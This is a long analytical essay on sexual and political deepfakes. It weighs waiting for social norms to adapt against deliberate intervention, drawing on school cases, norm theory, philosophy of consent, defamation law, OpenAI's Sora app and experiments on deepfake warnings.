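# Waiting or intervening while social norms adapt to new AI capabilities

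## Norms, new capabilities and the harm in between

A sexual deepfake is a realistic sexual image or video of a real person, made with AI and without that person's consent. Until recently, making one took some technical skill, but now it takes a photograph from a social media profile and a nudify app, software that turns a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude. Most laws, school rules and everyday manners took shape before this was possible, and people get hurt while those norms adapt.

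Hollingsworth and Brook (2025), in *13-year-old girl attacked a boy*, followed one such case at a middle school in Thibodaux, Louisiana. On the morning of 26 August 2025, a 13-year-old girl and two friends told the guidance counsellor they had heard from boys at the school that AI-generated nudes of girls were circulating on Snapchat, an app that deletes messages seconds after someone views them. A sheriff's deputy searched social media and found nothing, no student confessed, and the principal doubted that the pictures existed. "Kids lie a lot," the principal said later, at the girl's disciplinary hearing. Classmates spent the day making fun of her body. On the bus home she saw a boy showing the images to a friend. She slapped him, hit him again and, after two classmates joined in, climbed over a seat to punch and stomp on him. The school district expelled her. She spent more than ten weeks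 away from the school, began skipping meals, and went into therapy for depression and anxiety. Investigators found fake nudes of eight pupils and two adults, and the sheriff's department charged two boys with ten counts each of unlawfully spreading AI-made images. It did not charge the girl. The school board let her return on probation in November. The superintendent said the public had heard a one-sided story.

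Transition harm is the harm done between the arrival of a capability and the time when norms, laws and habits contain it. In Louisiana, that period continued after the state passed the law under which the sheriff's department charged the boys. The school district was still teaching a cyberbullying curriculum from 2018. Many educators elsewhere also know little about the risk, according to data reported in *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* (Banerji, 2026). *Louisiana lawmakers push bills targeting AI-generated child sexual abuse images* (Curtis, 2026) describes two further bills that the case prompted, which were moving through the legislature the following March.

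A society can wait for its norms to adjust to a capability like this, or it can intervene. Waiting relies on exposure, in which norms shift as people encounter the capability and its effects in ordinary life. Deliberate intervention is any planned attempt to change a norm or to reduce harm while it changes, such as a law, a campaign, a public pledge or a restriction on tools. Waiting is attractive because once everybody knows that any photograph can be turned into a nude, a nude no longer proves anything about the person it shows. Until then, however, the people who appear in these images are harmed.

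### What a social norm is

A social norm, as the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines it, is a pattern of behaviour that people follow because they expect most others to follow it and to think that it ought to be followed. *Diagnosing Norms* (2016), the opening chapter of her book *Norms in the Wild*, calls the first belief an empirical expectation and the second a normative expectation. The "others" are a person's reference network, the people whose conduct and opinion matter to the choice at hand. For a 13-year-old, that may be a year group and a few group chats.

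Suppose a boy receives a fake nude of a classmate. If his friends have a social norm against forwarding such images, he deletes it because he expects that they would do the same and would think less of him for passing it on. If he lost either belief, he might well forward it.

A convention needs only the empirical expectation. On 3 September 1967 Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right, and the change went smoothly because nobody wants to drive on the left while expecting everyone else on the right. Breaking a convention like that directly harms the person who breaks it. Social norms usually hold people back from something they are tempted to do, so they depend on disapproval, gossip or worse, and Bicchieri thinks they could easily break down without such sanctions. This is a reason to doubt that manners around deepfakes will settle on their own, since a boy who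 wants to amuse his friends, unlike a driver, gains nothing obvious from restraint.

A private moral belief doesn't depend on what others do. Someone who thinks it wrong to humiliate a classmate will delete the picture even if every friend forwards it. But such beliefs don't reliably predict what a group will do. Bicchieri cites figures from Burkina Faso in 2006, where 72.5% of women aged 15 to 49 had undergone genital cutting and only 11.1% supported the practice. Perhaps each woman thought she was nearly alone in disliking it. The survey covered women's attitudes but not their expectations of others, so it can't confirm this, and some of the gap must reflect the years between a woman's cutting and her interview. Still, teenagers may share sexual deepfakes even if they privately disapprove of them.

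A legislature can repeal a law by a vote, but nobody has a comparably simple way of changing a norm on purpose, a point that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) takes from the philosopher Ryan Muldoon. Norms do sometimes collapse quickly, when enough people abandon them that the rest gain by doing the same. Smoking in public without asking permission, for example, went abruptly from ordinary to unacceptable. But people will not necessarily abandon a norm because they experience the harm it causes. The same entry gives the example of corruption, which can persist even when it brings a society to the brink of collapse.

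### Two norms that can move apart

Two different norms might have protected the girl in Thibodaux. Under the audience norm, viewers do not believe a possibly fabricated image and hold nothing against the person it shows. Under the maker norm, making or sharing such an image is wrong and discredits whoever does it. The maker norm can stop an image from being made or shared, while the audience norm can only help once someone sees it.

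The audience norm must involve more than scepticism, because even an unconvincing fake can do harm. The girl's father, in CBS News' *Louisiana dad speaks out after students allegedly shared "extremely explicit" deepfake*, said that the pictures looked real and that nobody could tell the difference, which suggests that their quality was the problem. In an Australian case, however, the fake was crude. Ciccarelli (2026), in *Tarran's classmates were AirDropping a photo on the school bus*, describes a 16-year-old school captain whose schoolmates used a blemish tool to erase the bikini from a selfie and misspelt her name across the image. It looked so fake that she was relieved when she found it. Then a boy commiserated with her about her leaked nudes, and the rumours and prank calls continued until she finished school. The case didn't involve AI, and the account is one person's recollection.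 But if classmates will treat a picture that bad as real, or find it useful to pretend it is, their knowing that good fakes exist may not help the victim very much.

The two norms can also move in opposite directions. Suppose sexual deepfakes become common in a school. Pupils see so many that they stop treating a nude as evidence, which strengthens the audience norm. But they also learn that many of their classmates make deepfakes, which weakens the empirical expectation behind the maker norm. A boy caught with the app can then also argue that he did no harm because nobody was fooled.

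Norms could just as well move the other way. *A profile picture was all it took* (AIthropology Lab, 2026) recounts how minors in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used AI applications to put girls' faces on naked bodies and shared the results in two WhatsApp groups. A juvenile court gave fifteen of them a year's supervised release for twenty child pornography offences and twenty offences against moral integrity. At least a court, then, plainly condemned the makers, but that need not change how anyone treats the girls. In Union County, North Carolina, boys who made nudes from a softball photograph face juvenile charges, but the families say in Focal News' *Union County Mothers Speak Out After AI-Generated Nude Images of Their Daughters* (2026) that the response of the school and the community has left their daughters isolated. This is the families' own account, given to a local outlet, but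 it is plausible, because people can take an offence very seriously and still shun the person it happened to.

"Norms will adapt" is therefore an ambiguous prediction. Viewers could learn to discount fakes, or peers could come to condemn the people who make them. Condemnation could equally weaken with familiarity until making such images becomes normal (a process known as normalisation). Or the duty to avoid harm could pass to the victims, so that girls take down their photographs and lock their accounts, and those who don't are told afterwards that they should have known better. The girl in Thibodaux experienced something close to this when adults wanted to see pictures that the app had already deleted.

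These outcomes can occur together. Viewers might discount fakes while making them becomes routine, and most people would feel that the problem was solved. It would also be hard to tell from outside which outcome had occurred, because complaints would fall if fewer people were making images or if victims had stopped expecting anyone to act.

### From capability to harm, and where to intervene

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) divide the possible responses into two kinds. Capability-modifying interventions change which AI systems exist and who can get hold of them. Adaptation takes the spread of a capability as given and reduces the harm that follows from it. They compare this to the distinction in climate policy between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer climate.

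Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five stages: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Capability-modifying interventions act just before development or diffusion. Adaptation acts later and takes three forms. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly, defence tries to stop that use from causing initial harm, and remedy limits the impact once initial harm has occurred. The paper mentions non-consensual intimate images only in passing, as something that openly released models had already made possible, but the scheme fits a single sexual deepfake fairly well.

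| Stage | One sexual deepfake | What could act just before this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains an image model that can produce realistic nudes | Development intervention: the company trains the model without that ability |
| Diffusion | A nudify app built on the model reaches a pupil's phone | Diffusion intervention: the developer offers the model only through a service that it can filter, or an app store refuses the app |
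| Use | The pupil feeds in a classmate's profile picture | Avoidance: pupils know that the school and the police will act, or the picture is hard to copy |
| Initial harm | Other pupils see the fake | Defence: a platform blocks the file, or the first recipients refuse to pass it on |
| Impact | Mockery, missed schooling, depression | Remedy: adults believe the victim, get copies removed and arrange support |

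Punishment belongs under avoidance, even though it comes last, because it works as a threat. The charges in Louisiana may deter other boys, but they did nothing for the girl on the day she needed help.

The maker norm also belongs under avoidance, since the prospect of disgrace discourages the act. The audience norm is harder to place. If the initial harm is that classmates believe the picture, disbelief prevents it and counts as defence. But if the harm is that they have a naked likeness of her to look at, disbelief comes too late to prevent it and only reduces the impact. Bernardi and colleagues define an initial harm as, roughly, an event that by default leaves someone worse off or violates a right, which allows both readings. If belief were the whole harm, a perfect audience norm would eliminate it, and the case for waiting would be fairly strong. But to the extent that the image itself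 is the wrong, no change in how viewers respond can be enough.

Bernardi and colleagues argue against restricting AI tools without also adapting to them, because restrictions get harder to sustain as costs fall. By one estimate, the computing needed to train GPT-3, a 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, a company was offering the same performance for a tenth of that. Small teams can remove the safeguards from a model if they have its parameters, and some developers never add safeguards. Restrictions also block useful applications along with harmful ones.

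They lean towards intervening rather than waiting. In their view, some adaptation happens spontaneously, but it usually benefits from planning. Their example is the fall in pedestrian deaths in Britain, which they credit to speed limits and safety campaigns as well as more careful pedestrians. This is a historical parallel, and they do not measure how much each factor contributed, so it shouldn't be given too much weight. They also say that they make no claims about the merits of the particular measures they list.

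The scheme does not distinguish by who adapts, and this gap matters for intimate images. One form of avoidance is to deny the user a resource that the harmful act requires. If a girl deletes every photograph of herself for this reason, the scheme would count that as successful adaptation.

Later work has met a similar difficulty. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) draws on the 2024 paper to build indicators of how well a country could withstand harm from AI, covering its vulnerability and its capacity to cope with a shock and adapt over the longer term. The researchers tried the indicators on Australia, for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks, and found it hard to judge whether the country was doing well because there was no agreed standard to compare it with. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri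 and colleagues, 2026) adapts the indicators to assess how companies that deploy AI agents strengthen or weaken a society's resilience, using Microsoft's public documents as a trial. It acknowledges the objection that talk of resilience can shift responsibility to people downstream, who then have to "adjust". Neither paper looks at intimate images. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does list media literacy programmes among its resilience measures for AI-generated content, but it describes current efforts of this kind as "uneven and largely untested".

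### Fabricated video and voice

Besides sexual images, another case is fabricated video and voice used to deceive, such as a clip of a candidate making a speech that never took place, or a phone call in what sounds like a manager's voice asking for an urgent payment. In the election case, Bernardi and colleagues describe the use as making and circulating the fake, the initial harm as voters holding false beliefs, and the impact as an election result that departs from what voters want. For avoidance, they suggest criminal penalties for election interference. Defence includes public awareness campaigns and records of where media came from, and remedy ranges from open investigations to holding the vote again.

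Here the initial harm does lie in people believing the fake, so a change in the audience could in principle prevent it. But general disbelief would also be bad, because it creates a liar's dividend, the gain to someone who dismisses a true recording as fake because fakes are known to be common. This case needs a norm of checking before believing, either by looking for a second source or by ringing the manager back on a known number.

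Checking depends on the same two expectations as any other social norm. An employee who rings back has to expect that colleagues do it too and that the manager will approve. Under the audience norm, a classmate of a girl in a sexual deepfake should hold nothing against her, so he does not need to establish whether the picture is genuine. Voters and employees do need to know what is genuine, and an awareness campaign that teaches them only to doubt what they see and hear could add to the liar's dividend.

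## The case for letting norms adjust through exposure

The philosopher Thomas Wells makes the case for waiting in an essay on living with deepfake porn, first published on the website 3 Quarks Daily. Sexual deepfakes are trivially easy to make, and Wells argues that this is, or should be, common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Viewers should therefore presume that a sexual image of a real person is fake. Wells defines privacy as control over what other people think they know about you. Viewers who presume that a picture is fake don't think they have learned anything from it, so he concludes that it doesn't breach the privacy of the person it shows and that viewers should shrug it off.

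Wells leaves room for laws on sharing such images, and he accepts that the first victims suffer because viewers have not yet learned to disregard the pictures. His argument is therefore mainly about the norm a society should end up with, and he could be right about that even if the years of waiting went very badly. His reasoning about privacy also does not require people to tolerate those who make the images. A classmate who disregards the picture and treats the girl as before is following the audience norm. If he also does not care that a boy made it, the maker norm has gone.

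### From easy to fake to presumed fake

Few people would now dispute that fakes are easy to make. According to *Pornographic Deepfakes and Ugly Social Facts*, a student note in the Michigan Law Review, a realistic image takes seconds to make and a realistic video takes half an hour. One popular app processed more than 600,000 photographs within fifteen days of its launch. *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power* (Mahr, 2026) recounts that in early 2026 the chatbot Grok was undressing women in photographs on request, and hundreds of the resulting images spread across the social network X within days.

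Whether a viewer should presume that an image is fake depends on how many of the images in circulation are fake and what else the viewer knows, not just on how easy it is to fake. Anyone can type a letter and sign another person's name, yet most letters are genuine and people reasonably believe them. Suppose, for illustration, that nine fakes circulate for every genuine leaked nude. A viewer with no other information should give a picture a 10% chance of being genuine. Now suppose that the woman's former boyfriend posted it, and that this is five times as common with genuine leaks as with fakes. The odds rise from 1:9 to 5:9, or about a 36% chance, and a viewer who still presumes that the picture is fake does so mostly out of politeness. If ninety-nine fakes circulate for every genuine picture, the same clue raises the chance to only about 5%.

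The presumption that an image is fake becomes more reliable as fakes multiply. This supports Wells's argument but also poses a problem for it, because every additional fake depicts a real person.

Genuine and fabricated pictures can also come from the same person. In 2020 and 2021, Patrick Carey posted sexual deepfakes of former classmates on Long Island, with their names, addresses and phone numbers. According to the law review note, he faced criminal charges only because he had also posted an undoctored image of an underage victim. A viewer who presumed that everything was fake would have been wrong about that girl, but she might have welcomed the mistake. In cases like hers, the liar's dividend benefits the victim, who can let people think a real picture is fabricated. She loses this protection if she has to declare the picture genuine to get help, as the law at the time might have required.

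Wells could reply that viewers don't need to estimate anything. They could adopt a rule of drawing no conclusions about a person from a sexual image, as a juror sets aside evidence the judge has excluded. This rule would work no matter how many leaks were genuine. But following it is harder than disbelieving the images, and it is less clear that people would learn to do it just from seeing a lot of fakes.

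### What would make it common knowledge

Wide awareness of a capability is weaker than common knowledge of it. Every pupil in a school could know about nudify apps and still suspect that many of the others don't. If a fake of one girl went round, nobody might believe it, but everyone might think that others did. Being seen with her would then seem risky, so her friends would keep their distance and she would lose standing.

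Employers can react similarly. In the law review note's hypothetical, a company believes a candidate's explanation of the pictures but still withdraws its offer because hiring her doesn't seem worth the trouble. The note also cites a 2021 study by Kugler and Pace in which participants strongly indicated that appearing in a pornographic deepfake would affect a person's job prospects and general reputation. The study is now several years old and measured people's predictions, but predictions are what matter here, because people who expect others to think less of a victim have a reason to avoid her whatever they believe themselves.

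Surveys of awareness don't measure this. Thellufsen's Danish master's thesis, *Fra subordination til straf* (2025), quotes 2024 figures from Ofcom, the British communications regulator. Of people aged 16 and over, 43% said they had seen at least one deepfake online in the previous six months, and 9% were confident they could identify one. The low confidence might even support Wells's argument, since people who can't tell fakes from real pictures have more reason to doubt all pictures. But Ofcom's figures cover only what people had seen and how they rated their own abilities, and common knowledge depends on what people think about everyone else.

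Common knowledge usually requires an event that people witness together, so that each can see the others taking it in. If a head teacher showed the whole school a fake video of himself that a pupil had made that morning on a phone, no pupil could plausibly think the others hadn't heard about such fakes. A scandal that dominates the news for a week might do the same for a country. Ordinary exposure is a poor substitute, because a boy who opens a fake on his own phone, in an app that deletes it seconds later, learns that fakes exist but sees very little of what his classmates make of it. Wells's premise may therefore become true only if someone deliberately makes it so, and even a school assembly is a small intervention.

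When it is common knowledge that a picture is fake, it is still common knowledge that everyone has looked at it. In *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, Rini and Cohen (2022) imagine a politician whose opponents circulate a fabricated video of him having sex with a pig. Most people realise that it is probably fake, but they laugh along anyway. Journalists start asking coded questions, and he eventually calls a press conference to deny it. Rini and Cohen call this illocutionary harm, the harm of having to make a statement that one should never have had to make, and they think he suffers it even if everyone accepts the denial. If people routinely presumed that such videos were fake, he would at least be spared the press conference, but the jokes wouldn't necessarily stop, because they don't depend on anyone believing the video.

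### Privacy and consent

Wells's claim about privacy has some support from philosophers. Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, agrees that a fake made from a public photograph doesn't violate privacy, because nobody has intruded on anything the person did. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, doubts that the standard legal categories of privacy violation, such as intrusion and the disclosure of private facts, capture what is wrong with making such a fake. But both think that the person in the picture still has a complaint, which doesn't depend on what viewers believe.

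Benn starts with real photographs, arguing that a sexual picture of someone requires that person's own consent. Consenting to sex is different from consenting to a picture of it, so a hidden camera in a rented flat wrongs a couple even if they both consented to the sex. Benn argues that a picture is "of" someone because it looks like them and derives from a photograph taken of them. Editing a photograph usually preserves both links, so adding sexual content turns it into pornography of that person. Benn concludes that making a sexual deepfake without the subject's consent wrongs them before anyone else sees it.

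Kirkpatrick compares a deepfake to a forged cheque. Suppose A owes B £50 and intends to pay, but B steals A's chequebook, forges the signature and pays himself the £50. B has only what he was owed, but he has still wronged A, because it was for A to authorise the payment. In Kirkpatrick's view, a deepfake similarly takes over a person's authority to decide what is done with their face and body, even if it deceives no one.

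Wells's best reply is probably to compare deepfakes with fantasy. Carl Öhman, in an argument discussed on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2020), pointed out that it is hard to condemn a deepfake that its maker keeps entirely private without also condemning sexual fantasies about real people, which most of us tolerate. Nobody can veto how they appear in someone else's imagination. Centre for Free Expression's *Indicting Deepfakes* (2023) similarly describes deepfake porn as sexual fantasy or remix culture, while accepting that it may cause distress. FIPA's *Addressing deepfake porn doesn't require new criminal laws* also appeals to the social value of fantasy. Wells could say that a deepfake is worse than a fantasy only because it can circulate and people can believe it. Wells could then argue that laws on sharing deal with circulation, common knowledge deals with belief, and whatever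 is left is too slight to organise society around.

Kirkpatrick answers that a deepfake, unlike a fantasy that stays in someone's head, is made from the person's actual features. Kirkpatrick also admits to "a genuine intuition stalemate" over fakes that only the maker could ever see. Wells may be right about that narrow case, or at least not obviously wrong. Öhman's own solution is that even private deepfakes belong to a wider system that degrades women. Kirkpatrick thinks this explains why many deepfakes are so bad, but not why a rich and powerful man would also have a complaint about one.

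The stalemate matters less once other people see the picture, as they did in Thibodaux. Mahr describes how opponents of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub circulated a fabricated pornographic video of her in 2018. Few people believed it, but she received a torrent of sexual abuse and rape threats. Johanne Schmidt-Nielsen, a former member of the Danish parliament, found 22 fake nudes of herself in 2023, some with whip marks and blood. Thellufsen reports that she wrote that it was distressing to think that so many people had seen them, whether or not they believed the pictures were real. She also worried that people would tell her to pull herself together and stop playing the victim. If people simply shrugged at the pictures, it might feel roughly the same to her. Two cases involving prominent women can't show how common such reactions are, but Wells's argument predicts little harm in cases like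 these, and both women suffered considerable harm.

### Stigma as it is and as it ought to be

A version of the same question arises in American defamation law. A statement is defamatory if it would lower someone in the eyes of a substantial and respectable part of their community. A convincing sexual deepfake falsely implies that a woman posed for the picture or took part in pornography. Arguably, neither should count against her even if true. *Pornographic Deepfakes and Ugly Social Facts* discusses whether a court should go by the stigma people actually attach to such things or the stigma they ought to attach.

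A court that takes the realist approach to defamation compensates the damage that prejudice does, whether or not the prejudice is justified. A court that takes the normative approach refuses to recognise damage that comes from an unjustified prejudice, so as not to endorse it. American courts have increasingly refused for this reason to treat a false claim that someone is gay as defamatory. In 2017 a California court applied the same reasoning to a tabloid's false story that the fitness instructor Richard Simmons had changed sex. It acknowledged that many people were prejudiced against transgender people but declined to "validate those prejudices by legally recognizing them".

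The note argues that this would be a bad way to treat deepfakes. A man who made the pictures to shame a woman could escape liability by arguing that no enlightened person would think less of her for posing nude. Her community doesn't yet follow that norm, though, and she would still have lost the job. The note also doubts that a court endorses a prejudice merely by compensating someone for its effects. This seems right, and it applies to the exposure argument too. Even if viewers ought to shrug off such pictures, that is no reason to treat a victim as though they already do.

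The realist approach can also adapt as a norm changes. In *Stern v. Cosby* (2009), a federal court in New York cited opinion polls on gay marriage when it held that courts could no longer presume that being called gay damages a person's reputation, though a plaintiff could still prove that it had. Courts could treat sexual deepfakes the same way, compensating victims while the stigma lasts, but less often as it fades. If Wells is right about where norms are heading, courts would eventually award very little compensation.

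Viewers might come to shrug off sexual deepfakes because they no longer believe the pictures, or because they no longer care whether a woman posed for them. Wells relies on disbelief, and defamation law already has a rule for pictures that viewers know are fake. In *Byrd v. Hustler Magazine* (1983), a Florida court rejected a man's claim over a doctored photograph because the caption made the doctoring clear. For the same reason, someone who labels a sexual deepfake as fake will generally escape liability for defamation. If everyone presumed that such pictures were fake, that presumption would have the same effect as a label, and victims would need some other basis for a claim, such as the lack of consent that Benn describes.

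### Co-evolution and the Sora app

AI developers make a version of this argument that is more about timing. OpenAI released Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated videos, at the end of September 2025. In an a16z interview that October, *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, OpenAI's chief executive said that "society and technology have to co-evolve" and that a developer can't just drop a finished technology on the world at the end. Altman said people would very soon have to contend with video models that can "deepfake anyone". He thought this would mostly be great but would require some adjustment, so it was important to "give society a taste of what's coming". He cited ChatGPT as a precedent, saying that OpenAI had talked about very capable AI for years, but most people ignored it until they used the chatbot.

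Altman expected "some really bad stuff" to happen because of AI in general, as it had with earlier technologies, and he expected society to develop guardrails in response. This argument depends on the assumption that the capability is coming whatever any one company does, so the only choice is whether to meet it early or late. That is plausible for video models, although a popular release may also make the capability arrive sooner. OpenAI had other motives as well. Altman mentioned research and fun, and Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) describes the app as an attempt to capture attention, and potentially advertising money, from platforms such as TikTok. A company can have commercial reasons for a release that also educates people, but those reasons make it less likely that the company chose the design that would teach them most.

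The Sora app had more than a million downloads within a week and a half, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026). At launch, users could put themselves into a video, or their friends with permission, and the videos carried visible watermarks and embedded records of their origin, according to Axios' *Sora shows tech is still moving fast and breaking things*. One popular early video showed Altman shoplifting computer chips. Users also made deepfakes of celebrities, living and dead. After criticism, OpenAI stopped users from using a celebrity's likeness or voice without express consent and promised the owners of fictional characters more control. MacRumors reports that the new guardrails reduced interest in the app. By January, downloads had fallen 45%, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

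In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. The app and website went offline on 26 April, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. A planned deal in which Disney would have licensed more than 200 characters and invested $1 billion collapsed before any money changed hands. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) attributes the closure to the demand for computing power and the company's turn away from unprofitable consumer products, so the closure is poor evidence for or against co-evolution. Field's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (2026) reports that some civil society critics objected that the closure left people without redress for harms that were still "reverberating".

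It is unclear whether Sora taught the public what Altman intended. Many users must have learned how good AI video had become, but download figures don't measure what they concluded about the next clip they saw, or what they assumed other people knew. Sora's design may even have taught some users the wrong lesson, because people who get used to fakes that carry a watermark and mostly show people who agreed to appear might be more inclined to trust a clip without a watermark. This is speculation, and a before-and-after survey could have settled it.

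The clearest adaptation after the release was OpenAI's change to its own rules. Altman could fairly call that co-evolution, since he had promised to "take feedback and try to fix the missteps very quickly", and without a release the company might not have learned which rules it needed. But the change was a restriction on makers, which is a deliberate intervention, and there is no comparable sign of a new norm among viewers. The feedback also came from film studios, celebrities and others whom OpenAI had reason to listen to. A 13-year-old whose classmates use a nudify app has no similar influence over the company that makes it.

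### What would have to be true

The exposure argument would be sound for sexual deepfakes under certain conditions, most of which researchers could check. First, exposure would have to change what people expect others to believe. Researchers could ask pupils whether they would believe a nude image of a classmate was real, and then what share of their year they think would believe it. If exposure makes pupils less likely to believe the image but doesn't lower their estimate of how many others would, awareness has spread without becoming common knowledge, and victims will probably still lose friends.

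Disbelief would also have to change how people treat the person in the picture. An experiment could describe the same job candidate to two groups and tell one of them that a sexual deepfake of her is circulating and is definitely fake. If that group is less willing to hire her, knowing the picture is fake isn't enough. A variant could mention that some genuine pictures have leaked as well, to test whether people still presume a picture is fake when they know some are real. Experiments on warnings and on repeated viewing already address parts of these questions.

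If a fake picture does harm mainly because people believe it, victims whose classmates or colleagues all knew it was fake should be much less distressed than victims whose classmates or colleagues believed it was real. Ayyub's and Schmidt-Nielsen's accounts count against this, but a proper comparison would need many more cases, including people who shrugged off the fakes and whom reporters therefore never heard about.

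Finally, the maker norm would have to persist as fakes become familiar. Researchers could check this by asking pupils in schools with many incidents and in schools with few how wrong it is to make a fake. Even if the results of all these tests were favourable, waiting would still have to produce the new norm with less harm to the people in the pictures than a deliberate push towards it.

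## What exposure does to viewers, makers and victims

Wells's argument works only if people stop holding a picture against the person it shows once they know it is probably fake. Psychologists have mostly tested this with fabricated confessions and political speeches rather than sexual images. They have usually found that knowing a video is fake weakens its influence but doesn't remove it.

### Viewers who know that a video is fake

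*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) describes three experiments. In the first, 175 Americans read about John Carter, a fictional local official. Some of them were then warned that the specific video they were about to see was a deepfake. In the one-minute video, Carter, apparently on hidden camera in a bar, admits to taking a bribe. A control group got no warning and watched a version in which slot-machine noise covered the incriminating words. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". The control group averaged −0.40 and the warned group 0.87, a gap of almost one standard deviation.

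Of the 75 warned viewers, 52 said they thought the video was fake, and their average was also 0.87, so disbelief in the warning doesn't seem to explain the group's rating. The warned group was also much more inclined than the control group to think Carter unfit for a public position (1.45 against 0.13 on the same scale). Judging someone's fitness for a public position is fairly similar to an employer's decision about a job candidate, although the allegation here was bribery, not sex.

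In the second experiment, with 275 Americans, a warning that this particular video was a deepfake removed about 63% of its effect. Viewers who saw the fake without a warning averaged 2.14, those who had read the warning averaged 0.62, and the control group averaged −0.29. In the third experiment, 223 people in Britain watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to having eaten a burger. Without a warning, 87.5% of those who saw the fake version concluded from it that she had eaten one, and with a warning 56% did. Across the three experiments, between 45% and 54% of the viewers who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it to conclude that the person was guilty.

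The people in these videos were invented, so viewers knew nothing else about them. Clark and Lewandowsky say they can't rule out that some viewers treated the confession as a clue in a story. A girl's classmates have known her for years, so a fake of her might influence them less.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with a larger sample in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. They gave 1,250 people in Britain a written account of a fictional hit-and-run, and most then watched an AI-generated woman name a local politician as the driver. A warning made him seem less guilty, but warned viewers still thought he was guiltier than people who had seen no video did. But this warning said only that the content was "likely to be false", so it wasn't unreasonable for them to remain a little suspicious.

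Spotting a fake unaided doesn't seem to protect viewers either. In *Deepfaked online content is highly effective in manipulating people's attitudes and intentions*, Hughes, Fried and colleagues ran seven studies with 2,558 participants, who saw or heard a man called Chris say either very flattering or very unflattering things about himself. Even among participants who knew about deepfakes and recognised that they had just encountered one, those who got the flattering version liked Chris more than those who got the unflattering one, by about two standard deviations. They may have formed their opinion of Chris before they began to doubt the clip, which would make this a weaker test than one with a warning beforehand.

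Real politicians are a better test because viewers already have an opinion of them. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment that Michael Hameleers and colleagues ran over one week in 2021 with more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults. In the American fake, Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the Capitol rioters, and in the Dutch one, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, seemed to give an extreme anti-immigrant speech. Participants found the fakes far less believable than genuine speeches, yet they thought less of both politicians afterwards. The drop was largest among the politicians' own supporters. A fact-check made people believe the videos even less but didn't repair the reputations.

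Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week, which is the most encouraging result here for those who favor waiting. But those participants could forget the clip. A pupil whose picture stays in a group chat sees the same classmates every day, and any of them can bring it up again.

*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports a more favourable result for fact-checks. In an experiment with 2,085 participants, fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially harmed an innocent politician, while text-only fakes did not. Videos made with simple editing did as much harm as those made with AI. A journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage and sometimes eliminated it.

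The results may differ because the two groups of participants started with different beliefs. Hameleers's participants mostly disbelieved the videos already, so they learned little from a correction, and something other than belief had probably lowered their opinion. Dan's participants may have believed the scandal until they read that it was false. If so, corrections undo the harm that comes from belief but leave the rest. A fact-check is also a deliberate intervention, and journalists won't write one for a video shared in a group chat.

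### Seeing fakes repeatedly

Repeated exposure could make people more credulous. NTU Singapore's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe their claims* (2025) describes a study in which 8,070 people in eight countries watched viral deepfakes of Kim Kardashian, Mark Zuckerberg, Vladimir Putin and Tom Cruise. Those who had already seen a clip on social media were more likely to believe what it claimed. The researchers attribute this to the illusory truth effect, in which a statement seems truer because it is familiar.

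The NTU researchers did not control who had seen the clips before. People who had come across the Kardashian video may have used social media more, or followed accounts that presented it as genuine, and people who believed it may have been more likely to remember it. Hameleers's team did control how often participants saw a fake. A second viewing did not make its claims more believable, although it further damaged Pelosi's reputation. The NTU study therefore cannot establish its headline's claim that repetition causes belief.

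Both studies repeated the same fake. Wells has in mind people who meet many fakes and learn from them that any picture could be one. A general warning that deepfakes exist teaches roughly that lesson, and Clark and Lewandowsky tried one in their second experiment. They also filmed a real version of the bribery confession with an actor. These were the average ratings of Carter's guilt, against −0.29 in the control group:

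| Warning before the video | Fake confession | Real confession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| General: deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific: this video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The general warning reduced the fake's influence almost as much as the specific one did. This is probably the best experimental evidence for Wells's position, because it suggests that people who merely know about deepfakes rely on a video less. The general warning didn't make people any more likely to say that the video was a deepfake. They seem to have become warier of video in general, since the real confession also lost about 28% of its effect. The fake lost more, but with only about 40 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

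Other researchers have also found that general warnings make people doubt real content. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, researchers told participants that at least one of the videos they would see was a deepfake. Only 21.6% identified only the fake, and nearly half marked more than one video as fake. Spearing and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that general warnings do little or nothing to help people detect deepfakes and often reduce trust in all content. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against using general warnings.

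### The liar's dividend

The bottom right-hand cell of the table is a rough measure of the liar's dividend. Viewers in that group watched a real confession falsely labelled as a deepfake, and the label cut its effect by about a third. A guilty official who could get his confession labelled this way would benefit considerably, though most viewers would still think he had done it.

The third experiment's results were less clear. A false label on the influencer's real confession lowered belief that she had eaten the burger from 2.00 to 1.56, a difference that could be due to chance, and viewers were not significantly more likely to call the video fake. In both experiments the label looked like a notice from a social media platform. Clark and Lewandowsky didn't test denials by the person in the video. That person has an obvious motive to lie, so most people might give a denial less weight than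 a platform's label, while loyal supporters might give it more.

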